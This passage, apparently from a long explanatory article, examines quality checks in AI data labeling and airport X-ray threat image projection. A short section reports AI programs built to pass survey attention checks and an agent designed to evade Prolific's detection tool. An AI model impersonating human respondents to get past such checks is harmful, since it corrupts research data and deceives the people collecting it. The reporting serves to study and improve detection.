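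Researchers have mostly measured delegation in writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarize an abstract. The researchers warned that the rate might not apply to tasks less suited to chatbots. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes a larger experiment, run in July 2023 with 720 workers. Asking workers not to use a language model, and showing them the text as an image so that they could not copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6 to 15.9 percent.

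*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred of them had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 of those had noticed text from language models in their data. This figure doesn't show what share of workers used language models, and it leaves out any use the researchers missed. The most common signs were a writing style typical of AI and suspiciously fast answers, which workers can avoid by editing a chatbot's text or waiting before submitting it. Of the researchers who had taken precautions, 61 percent had used attention checks. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

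The latest measured rate of language model use by workers appears to be 34 percent, the share of Prolific participants who said they had used one for open-ended questions. Velutharambath and colleagues cite this figure from a paper published in 2025. Some participants will have been reluctant to admit it, so the true share may have been higher. There seems to be no comparable figure for people who rank chatbot answers or draw boxes, and the rate could differ widely between such tasks. A registered trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, is meant to combine self-reports with signs such as copying and pasting for about 4,000 online participants, but it also concerns surveys.

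### An AI that passes attention questions

A language model can also fill in an entire survey without a person reading the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program built to do this. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, which included simple instructions, reading comprehension and a logic puzzle.

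Westwood reports several totals that can look inconsistent. The 99.8 percent is the share of correct answers to 20 attention questions, each asked 300 times, with 10 wrong out of 6,000. The whole study comprised 43,800 evaluations of 139 questions in 6,700 trials. Westwood also calls the 6,000 answers trials, but the word must mean something different there. If every trial were a single answer, only 700 would remain for the other 119 questions, which is too few because Westwood repeated each core experiment 300 times. The 6,700 trials are probably runs through a set of questions, and the 6,000 answers are part of the 43,800 evaluations.

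The result is strong evidence that attention questions can't show that a person is present. It doesn't establish how many survey responses come from such programs, and Westwood did not test gold questions in labeling work.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper confuses three things: a person using a chatbot to help with some answers; a program completing a survey after a person gives it the link; and a program joining a survey company's pool of participants by itself, getting invited to surveys and keeping its account without being noticed. They say that Westwood demonstrated only the second, while the alarming claims depend on the third. Platforms such as Prolific track accounts over time and check devices, so passing one survey's questions is not enough. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, which prevents others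 from checking the result.

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The reply's distinction is still useful, and Westwood's figures on attention questions do not depend on how the dispute is settled.

In February 2026, before Rothschild and colleagues submitted their reply, Prolific published a test of its own tool for detecting AI. Five AI agents, one of them built by Prolific to avoid detection, each completed a survey 25 times. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool correctly classified all 125 of these surveys and all 124 completed by people. Prolific's own account, *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), reports that 125 people were recruited.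 One person may have dropped out of the analysis, but neither source explains the difference.

A perfect score on 125 surveys is compatible with a miss rate of about 2 percent, and only five agents produced those surveys, so Prolific's tool could do much worse against a different one. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify Prolific's claims because the company has not given them access to the tool. Rothschild and colleagues make much the same complaint about Westwood's code. Both sides have a reason for secrecy, since publishing the tool or the code would help people who want to cheat, but readers have to take both results partly on trust.

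The same test gives a less extreme result than Westwood's for ordinary attention questions. People passed them 86 percent of the time and AI agents 68 percent. Most of the agents did well, and only Prolific's custom agent failed often. If half of all respondents were AI agents like these, a pass would raise the probability that a respondent was human from 50 percent to only 56 percent. A harder test, a set of visual illusions, caught every agent but also flagged 29 percent of the people.

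Gordon also led a study, funded by Prolific, of how common AI agents are in practice. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms. Its checks flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Differences in data quality between the platforms' human respondents were several times larger than the effect of AI. If these figures are right, programs that take surveys unaided were still rare in 2026, at least outside Mechanical Turk. However, Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

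These figures leave out most people who use a chatbot for help, because Prolific's new tool looks for signs of automation, and a person who enters a chatbot's answer by hand is not automated. Prolific has a separate check for written answers that looks at behavior such as pasting text and switching browser tabs. But choosing the better of two chatbot responses takes a single click, which gives such a check much less to examine than a typed paragraph does.

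## Spot-checks by a second reviewer

A company can also have a second person redo a sample of a worker's labels. This avoids the main weakness of gold questions, because the company can pick the sample after the worker has finished, so the worker can't recognize which labels will be checked. But every spot-check takes a reviewer's time, and its value depends on how carefully the reviewer works.

### Workers, reviewers and auditors

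*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline for labeling images. A model suggests labels, a worker corrects them, and a reviewer accepts the result, rejects it or asks for changes. An auditor may then check the reviewer's decisions, for example by comparing them with known answers.

The amount of checking varies by project. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training AI safety filters, project leads re-marked at least 15 percent of items, chosen at random, and sent the annotators corrections with brief explanations. *StarFlow* (2025) describes a labeling company that put every annotation through at least three review stages. For *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance tasks, two people typically reviewed each item, and about 40 percent of items were revised at least once. The reviewers therefore did more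 than approve everything, but the revision rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

The design of the review screen matters as much as how often reviewers check. If the screen shows the worker's label beside an "approve" button, a reviewer can pass item after item without reading any of them, much as a train driver can press a vigilance button without paying attention. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a language model's suggested label and highlights the relevant claims. To discourage reviewers from simply trusting the model, the system makes them choose a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion, though a reviewer in a hurry can still copy it.

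Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer is safer. For *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, two annotators independently judged 760 records, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Neither annotator could see the original label when judging whether a résumé suited a job. But a blind second review takes as long as the first, so companies have a reason to use it sparingly.

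### When paying attention pays

Suppose attending to an item takes a worker an amount c of time or effort. A reviewer re-marks the item with probability p, and a worker who fails the check loses L. Even careful workers sometimes fail, with probability f, because they make a mistake or the reviewer does. Not attending raises the chance of failing from f to f + d.

A worker who attends can expect to lose c + p × f × L per item. One who doesn't attend saves the effort but can expect to lose p × (f + d) × L. Subtracting one from the other removes f, so attending pays when

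p × d × L ≥ c.

If paying attention costs $0.20, reviewers re-mark 5 percent of items and d is 0.4, then 0.05 × 0.4 × L must be at least $0.20. The loss L must therefore be at least $10, or 50 times the cost of paying attention. At a wage of $15 an hour, $0.20 is 48 seconds of work and $10 is 40 minutes.

A d of 0.4 is realistic for a clear question with two equally common answers. If the worker and the reviewer are each right 95 percent of the time, they agree on about 90 percent of items, while a guesser agrees with the reviewer on 50 percent. Other conditions can require much larger losses.

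| Situation | Chance of re-marking (p) | Added chance of failing (d) | Loss needed (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question, 5% re-marked | 5% | 0.4 | $10 |
| Re-marking at the *Aegis2.0* rate | 15% | 0.4 | $3.33 |
| Very few checks | 1% | 0.4 | $50 |
| Close calls, where careful people often disagree | 5% | 0.1 | $40 |
| Nine in ten items have the same right answer | 5% | 0.045 | $89 |

In the last case, someone who always gives the common answer agrees with the reviewer on 86 percent of items, almost as often as a careful worker does. When faults are rare, people are more likely to stop paying attention, and it is harder to catch them when they do.

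The penalty also has to be large compared with the pay for one item. In the first example, if a label earns $1 and the worst outcome is losing that dollar, reviewers would have to re-mark half of all items. Most of the penalty L therefore has to come from losing something larger, such as a bonus or access to future work. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that harsh enough penalties could make even rare checks effective, but that in most real applications a worker's pay can't go below zero.

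### Who checks the reviewers?

A careless reviewer who approves everything weakens workers' incentive to be careful. If reviewers look properly at only half the items they re-mark, the real chance of a check falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the necessary loss doubles to $20. If they never look, no penalty is large enough. A reviewer who rejects labels at random also weakens the incentive, because careful and careless workers then fail at more similar rates and d shrinks.

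Kothari and colleagues give a formula for the final error rate when a reviewer sees every item. It is the model's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors the worker misses and by the share of those that the reviewer also misses.

- If the worker and the reviewer each catch 80 percent of the errors that reach them, 0.6 percent of the labels end up wrong.
- If the reviewer catches only 20 percent, 2.4 percent end up wrong.
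- If both catch only 20 percent, 9.6 percent end up wrong.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch an error the worker missed as any other error. This assumption is optimistic if both trusted the same plausible suggestion.

Spot-checks correct very few errors directly. If the reviewer sees 5 percent of the items in the first example, the error rate falls from 3 percent to about 2.9 percent. A company that relies on spot-checks is therefore counting on them to identify poor workers or to make everyone more careful.

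Reviewers need an incentive too, and the same condition applies to them. If workers get 95 percent of labels right, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 95 percent of the time. A careful reviewer might be right 99 percent of the time, so d is only 0.04. With the same cost of attending and the same 5 percent chance of an audit, the reviewer would need to have $100 at stake. The more accurate the workers are, the harder it is to catch a lazy reviewer.

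An auditor can raise d by planting known mistakes in the reviewer's queue, since a reviewer who approves everything will miss them all. This works only if the reviewer can't tell which items were planted.

Spot-checks can also be arranged in a hierarchy. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues for students who grade one another's work. Teachers check only the top layer of students, whose grades become the standard for the layer below, and so on down. In theory, if the top layer has a strong enough reason to be accurate, so does every layer beneath it. But students have to know which layer they are in and trust that the layer above is grading accurately.

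Little is known about how well real reviewers and auditors perform. Kothari and colleagues, who all work for the data company Centific, argue that companies should check earlier in the pipeline, before people have spent time on bad suggestions. They say they have not tested this and know of no study comparing detection rates between stages. Of the 47 papers on label quality they surveyed, only two stated at what stage the checking took place.

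### Paying people to agree

Comparing workers with one another, an approach known as peer prediction, is cheaper than using reviewers. In the simplest version, called output agreement, two people label the same item and each earns a reward if their answers match. If everyone else is careful, a worker's best chance of matching them is to be careful too.

People can also agree on something superficial. Gao and colleagues use the example of students grading essays, who can see length and formatting at a glance. Xu and colleagues apply the idea to AI training, where workers can tell which answer sounds authoritative more easily than which is true. If they reward the authoritative tone, they may encourage a model to make things up.

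Suppose a match pays $1, the two answers are equally common, and careful workers are right 95 percent of the time. Careful workers match each other about 90 percent of the time, so they earn about 70 cents an item after subtracting the 20-cent cost of paying attention. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always match and keep the whole dollar. Workers can fall into this pattern without arranging it. If length is unrelated to quality, nobody gains by being the first to stop, because a lone careful worker would match the others only half the time.

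Gao and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For every payment scheme that relies only on people's reports and requires no advance knowledge of how their judgments are distributed, there is some situation in which everyone does better by reporting a cue that takes no effort than by making a careful judgment. In their proof, the cue has the same statistical pattern as careful judgments, so the scheme has to pay the same for both.

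The paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse" then examines whether agreement payments could at least reduce the number of spot-checks. It compares two systems that both reward people for matching a trusted grader on the items the grader checks. For all other items, one system pays a fixed amount and the other pays for agreement. Under the paper's assumptions, the system with agreement payments needs at least as many checks as the simpler one.

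With the $1 rewards above, the simple system has to check 49 percent of items before attending is worth the effort. If the company also pays for agreement on unchecked items, it has to check 59 percent before workers as a group earn more by being careful than by picking the longer answer. If everyone else is picking the longer answer, a lone worker has no reason to stop doing so until the rate reaches 77 percent. With agreement payments, spot-checks have to outweigh the reward for going along with everyone else as well as the effort of attending.

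The result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone sees exactly the same cue without effort, and the cue is unrelated to quality. People make either a full effort or none. The reward for matching the trusted grader is fixed, and the total payment is the sum of the payments for each item.

Xu and colleagues dispute the general claim. They point out that a company can reduce the number of checks by raising the reward, which follows from p × d × L ≥ c. Companies can also pay workers by how they rank against each other, which often motivates effort more cheaply than paying for each item. They also object that the theorem applies only if everyone following the cue already pays better than everyone being careful, even when care takes no effort. They think this amounts to assuming from the start that agreement payments don't work.

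One proposed measure of a payment scheme is its spot-check equivalence, the share of items a company would have to check against the truth to motivate people equally well. In one simulation, 50 workers labeled 500 items, with five workers on each item. When the aim was to get 60 percent of full effort, simply paying workers for agreeing with each other did better than checking 60 percent of the items.

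Workers in the simulation who made no effort answered at random, so they had no cue to agree on. The result shows that agreement payments can work well when careless people make unrelated mistakes. The payments worked much less well when overall effort was low, because careful workers were then compared with unreliable colleagues. Xu and colleagues accept that many real settings have cues that take little effort to spot, and that the 2016 paper may still be a strong criticism of agreement payments there. Choosing between chatbot answers seems to be such a setting, since everyone can see length and tone.

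Agreement between reviewers can also depend on which of them is more forceful. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces Varsha Bansal's investigation of people who rate Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. A second rater received the same cases, and when the ratings differed, the two raters held a "consensus meeting". One worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. The final ratings would then match, even though the rater who gave in might have been right.

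For matters of taste, a company might check whether each annotator's answers are consistent with one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They argue that the usual method, comparing annotators with experts, works poorly for preferences because careful people can legitimately differ. Their model assumes that careless annotators pick at random, but one who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and could pass the check.

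### Checking some answers more often

Spot-checks take less work if the chance of a check depends on the answer. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, studied students who choose between two grades and earn a reward only when a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. They proved that the assistant has less work if one grade is more likely to be checked than the other.

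Setting a separate check rate for each answer can save many checks when one answer is common. Suppose nine in ten items are acceptable, workers and reviewers are each right 95 percent of the time, paying attention costs a worker $0.20 per item, and a worker earns $10 when a checked label matches the reviewer's. With one rate for all answers, reviewers have to check 44 percent of items. With two rates, they can check about 4 percent of the "acceptable" labels and 24 percent of the "faulty" ones, or about 7 percent of all items. A lazy worker who labels everything acceptable is then rarely checked, and so rarely gets paid.

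If the company instead takes away $10 for each mismatch, it should reverse the two rates and check 24 percent of the "acceptable" labels and 4 percent of the "faulty" ones, about 21 percent overall. Checking "acceptable" labels more often fits the common suspicion of people who never find anything wrong.

These savings depend on knowing roughly how common each answer is and how accurate people are. Zarkoob and colleagues also assume only two possible grades. They find, counterintuitively, that when several students have graded the same assignment, using the assistant's grade to check all of them can increase the assistant's total work. The company saves effort by sometimes ignoring a check it has already paid for, which lets it set a separate checking rate for each answer.

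### Scale AI's work for Google

The business magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents from Scale AI, a data labeling company, about Bulba Experts, a program to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore summarizes the magazine's report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Bulba Experts was supposed to employ specialists, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with "spam", which included gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT.

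A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve the work, told *Inc.* that there were no background checks and too few people to track down the spammers. The manager said the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some the company caught came back using software that hid their location.

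If these accounts are accurate, two parts of the incentive condition failed at once. There were too few reviewers to make a check likely, and a worker who could return after a ban had little to lose.

Scale AI rejected the story. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, as saying it contained "so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track." He said the documents showed that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. In the statement, he doesn't deny that workers submitted spam, and the documents, as *Inc.* describes them, don't establish how much of it reached Google. Settling that would require the error rate in the delivered data, which neither side published.

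Bans are also less effective when people trade accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offer accounts on labeling platforms, including Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier. Some account owners in richer countries let someone elsewhere do the work and split the pay with them. One man in Kenya said he worked on a Canadian's account for half the earnings. A reviewer may then build up a quality record for a person who has never labeled anything.

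Some of the sellers are frauds themselves. AlgorithmWatch paid one $100 and never received an account. Outlier said it verified every contributor's identity and investigated suspicious accounts promptly, but it did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the registered person did the work. Another man in Kenya complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its controls catch at least some of these accounts.

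### Time limits, pay and mistaken reviewers

Companies can make it easier for reviewers to pay attention by giving them enough paid time, but many seem to do the opposite. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. One worker described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the review took ten minutes, the worker got paid for five.

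At $15 an hour, five unpaid minutes cost $1.25. With the same 5 percent chance of a check and a d of 0.4, the loss needed to make attention worthwhile rises from $10 to $62.50. Paying for the extra five minutes might be cheaper than hiring enough reviewers to enforce unpaid care.

Google's raters told Bansal about similar pressure. One had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but within about six months she had only 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not worry about what she was putting out. Workers have a good reason to rush if they are more likely to get into trouble for slow work than for bad work. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the ratings were one of many data points it used to measure its systems and did not directly affect its algorithms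 or models.

Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage further. Of the 160 workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66 percent spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours a week and waits another eight hours without pay effectively earns about $11.80 an hour.

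Reviewers can also be wrong. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told the researchers that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down the worker's answer. Managers discouraged an appeal and advised the worker to raise their average by doing more good work. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, a moderator named Aman says ambiguous posts from a conflict zone lowered reviewers' scores and bonuses. An automated system had required an instant yes-or-no decision on each post.

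The incentive condition does not reflect this unfairness, because the chance that a careful worker fails cancels out of it. In the example with a $10 loss, careful workers disagree with the reviewer on nearly 10 percent of checked items, and some of those disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes. If a company checks less often and raises the penalty to compensate, the average loss stays the same, but each mistaken rejection costs the worker more. At a 1 percent chance of a check, one mistaken rejection costs $50, more than three hours' pay.

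Workers also can't respond sensibly to a penalty they don't understand. Only 14 percent of those surveyed said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of those went unpaid during the suspension. Researchers from the unions and TechEquity recruited participants through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

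Higher pay should make people work more carefully for fear of losing their jobs, but only if careful work helps them keep those jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports much higher rates for some expert AI trainers, at $150 an hour or more, though in insecure work. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026), four current and former contractors for Uber's AI training business said it paid more per hour than their earlier AI training jobs. The same article reports complaints about opaque dismissals. If workers can't tell why their colleagues were dismissed, they have little reason to think careful labeling would protect them.

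## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Many airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. They plant these threats because real bombs and guns are so rare that a second person could spot-check thousands of bags without finding one that the first screener had missed. Missing a planted weapon endangers nobody because it exists only on the screen.

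### From stored picture to score

The check works in five steps:

1. The software picks a bag at random and a threat from its library of stored images. Airports typically do this for 1 to 4 percent of bags.
2. It places the threat at a random position in the image and adjusts its color and brightness to suit its material and the objects that overlap it.
3. The screener either clears the bag or presses a button to report a threat.
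4. If the screener reports a threat, a message reveals at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further.
5. If the screener misses the fictional threat, a message says so. The system records a hit or a miss.

A screener's score is the percentage of projected threat images they detect. European rules require more training for screeners who score below a minimum, and some airports also reward or penalize them based on their scores.

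Projecting fake threats into X-ray images is a performance check, because the screener has to find a weapon among a passenger's belongings. A screener could catch every fake threat by reporting every bag, but colleagues would soon tire of searching them all.

Screeners of checked baggage often sit far from the bags, so the projection software can show them a stored image of an entire bag. Airport staff can inspect these images beforehand and remove any that look wrong. The software can't show a stored image of an entire bag at a passenger checkpoint, because the screener can see which bag is going through the machine.

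### Why rare weapons are easy to miss

Planted threats also make weapons seem more common, which matters because people often miss things they rarely see, a problem called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, people's miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect depends on how rare the targets are, not on how long someone has been watching.

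In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction is hardly in doubt. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reviews eye-tracking research showing that people also look at fewer objects before giving up when targets are rare.

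In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets improve detection. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10 percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays raised detection of the ordinary targets. In a later experiment, students looked for two letters, and the researchers planted one four times as often as the other. Detection rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent for the letter planted more often and from 66.9 to 69.9 percent for the other, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Planted targets helped even without feedback, although students who received feedback did better overall.

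The planted displays in the first experiment raised the share of targets from 10 to 25 percent, whereas planted threats at an airport raise it from almost nothing to perhaps 3 percent. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2 to 5 percent of images, so even with planted threats, airport screeners are still in the range where people miss many targets.

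Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted projection compared with airports that had not, though the airports may also have differed in other ways. A second reader is another possible remedy. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. This comparison doesn't show whether planting is better than doing nothing, but an organization that can afford a second reader may not need it.

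### Do the projected threats look real?

If projected weapons look fake, screeners could score well by spotting fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. After correcting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34 percent looked unrealistic in at least one of two ways.

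Some images with projected threats had one or both of two problems. In 24 percent of images, there was a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle while everything else lay flat. In 26 percent, the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. Both problems were much more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray. Of those images, 65 percent had at least one of the problems, compared with 8 percent of images of bags.

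Only some oddities in an image make the threat easier to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with many harmless ones. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers suggest that a tilted object catches the eye before the viewer knows what it is, whereas a viewer must see a bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe.

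The researchers estimated that without the tilted threats, the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Easy bags distorted the scores far more. When the researchers left out images with little clutter, detection was about 10 percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener's score probably overstates how well they would detect a real attack, even if every projected weapon looked completely realistic.

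The estimate covers only flaws that screeners could point out when asked. People may also react to subtler cues without knowing it, and screeners so rarely see a real bomb that they may not know what one should look like.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into moderately cluttered bags. They would still put some on trays, because screeners who never saw a threat on one might stop looking carefully at trays.

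### Learning the library

A screener can also improve by learning to recognize the stored images. The best data come from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport's two types of X-ray machine each had a library of about 1,000 images, which showed only about 250 objects from four angles each.

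The average screener saw 345 projected images in half a year, which at that rate comes to 2,760 in four years. If the two libraries contained different objects and none had changed, a screener who stayed all four years would have seen each object five or six times. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year, which slows screeners in learning to recognize the objects but doesn't prevent it.

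The average detection rate rose over the four years but stayed below 90 percent for the first two and a half. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images in the library. Buser and colleagues could not tell which from their data. An airport could test this by adding new images and checking whether screeners detect them as often as the old ones.

A careless screener gains less from recognizing projected guns than a careless labeler gains from recognizing gold questions. By the time the screener can tell that a gun is projected, he has usually already found it, so he can't use that recognition to decide which bags to search carefully.

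The greater danger is that screeners learn to search for what the library contains. When Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes, the students looked first at letters that resembled the frequently planted target. In another of their experiments, planting only one of two targets did not improve detection of the other. Bombs made up 60 percent or more of both libraries at the European airport, so screeners there had much less practice with knives and none with weapons missing from the libraries.

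The planted items don't have to match real threats exactly. Becker and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, planted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives. But letters are far simpler than weapons, and nobody knows how much a real weapon can differ from the planted ones before the benefit disappears.

### How many images it takes to judge a screener

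A detection rate measured from few images depends heavily on luck. If a screener's true rate is p and the airport projects n images, the measured rate typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. For a true rate of 80 percent and 100 images, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

| Projected images | Standard error | Range of about 95% of scores |
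|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 4 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 2 points | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 78% to 82% |

Halving the error takes four times as many images. At the European airport, the software aimed to add a threat to 2.9 percent of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to receive 100 projected images.

Suppose an airport requires retraining for anyone who scores below 75 percent on 100 images. A screener whose true rate is 80 percent would fail about 9 percent of the time. If all 500 of the airport's screeners had that true rate, more than 40 would go to retraining because of bad luck. With 400 images each, only two or three would.

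Ranking screeners is also difficult. If one screener's true detection rate is 80 percent and another's is 85 percent, the weaker one will score at least as high on 100 images about one time in five. Such scores can identify someone who detects only half of the threats, but they are too imprecise for awarding a bonus that depends on a few percentage points.

Buser and colleagues studied the same problem in terms of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. They cite 0.7 as enough for comparing groups and at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals. On average, the airport needed 125 images per screener in each half-year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The number needed is proportional to r/(1 − r), where r is the reliability, which is why 0.9 takes almost four times as many images as 0.7.

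As detection improved, it took more images to measure a screener's performance reliably. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82 percent of screeners had seen fewer. When most screeners score around 90 percent, the real differences between them are small, so luck accounts for more of the variation in their scores. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

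Easy images had made individual scores unreliable in an earlier study. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared 333 checkpoint screeners' scores on odd and even days. Even with seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33. Most of these screeners scored very high, perhaps because they had spent several weeks with the same image library before the study began. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, who had a harder library, the correlation was 0.70 with one month of data.

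Planting more images can't correct for differences in how readily screeners report a bag. Someone who reports many bags will catch more planted weapons than an equally sharp-eyed colleague who reports few. In Hofer and Schwaninger's checkpoint study, the rate at which screeners reported threats when the software had planted none ranged from 0 to 19 percent. Checkpoint systems can't easily adjust for this, because many of those reports concern real violations, such as an oversized bottle. With checked baggage, the software can also show stored images of harmless bags and count false alarms directly.

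### Sending real weapons through the checkpoint

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item past the screeners. The X-ray image is real, and the test can also cover pat-downs and bag searches. Buser and colleagues compared projected-image scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, all with the item hidden in a bag.

Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests, a lower rate than on projected images. Those who scored higher on projected images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with odds of success nearly 1.5 times as high, which would raise a 79 percent chance to about 85 percent. The scores therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real weapons, but an airport can't assume that screeners who detect 90 percent of projected weapons will detect 90 percent of real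 ones.

Schwaninger and Sterchi worked on this study and both studies of realism, and they are affiliated with CASRA, the firm that sells screening tools. Other evidence is less consistent. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of score in one dataset and none in another.

Covert tests are too rare to replace projection. Screeners at the European airport averaged about 2.5 tests each over four years. For a screener with a true detection rate of 80 percent, three tests give a standard error of 23 percentage points. The tests are much better at measuring the airport as a whole, because the standard error across all 1,184 is about 1 point.

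They also prevent a mistake that projection can encourage. A message that there is no fictional threat in a bag means that whatever the screener saw is really there, but a screener who has only ever seen fictional threats may take it to mean that the bag is safe.

A covert test's pass rate depends heavily on how well the testers hide the threat. According to the statistical model in Buser and colleagues' study, a typical screener would find a gun in about 82 percent of the easiest tests and 35 percent of the hardest. The airport's staff reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the result, which may exaggerate the gap.

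Differences in difficulty may partly explain why American results look so much worse. Good Morning America (2017) cites a 2015 ABC News report that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past screening 95 percent of the time. Lawmakers called the results of another round in 2017 poor, though a source familiar with the results said they had improved. These figures cover the whole checkpoint, so they don't show how many failures happened at the X-ray screen.

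The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, has also had trouble with its own tests. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that some airports had failed to report projected-image results between 2009 and 2014. Pass rates from one of the TSA's covert testing programs were also unreliable and, FEDweek reports, probably too high. GAO reviewed the tests again in *Aviation Security* (2019). According to Defense Daily, it found that the TSA office that looked for weaknesses in technology produced good data, but the office that tested screeners' performance could not ensure the quality of its results.

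Becker and colleagues note that US data on projected images are secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the screeners who missed so many real weapons in 2015 had been scoring well on projected ones.

### Twenty minutes at the screen

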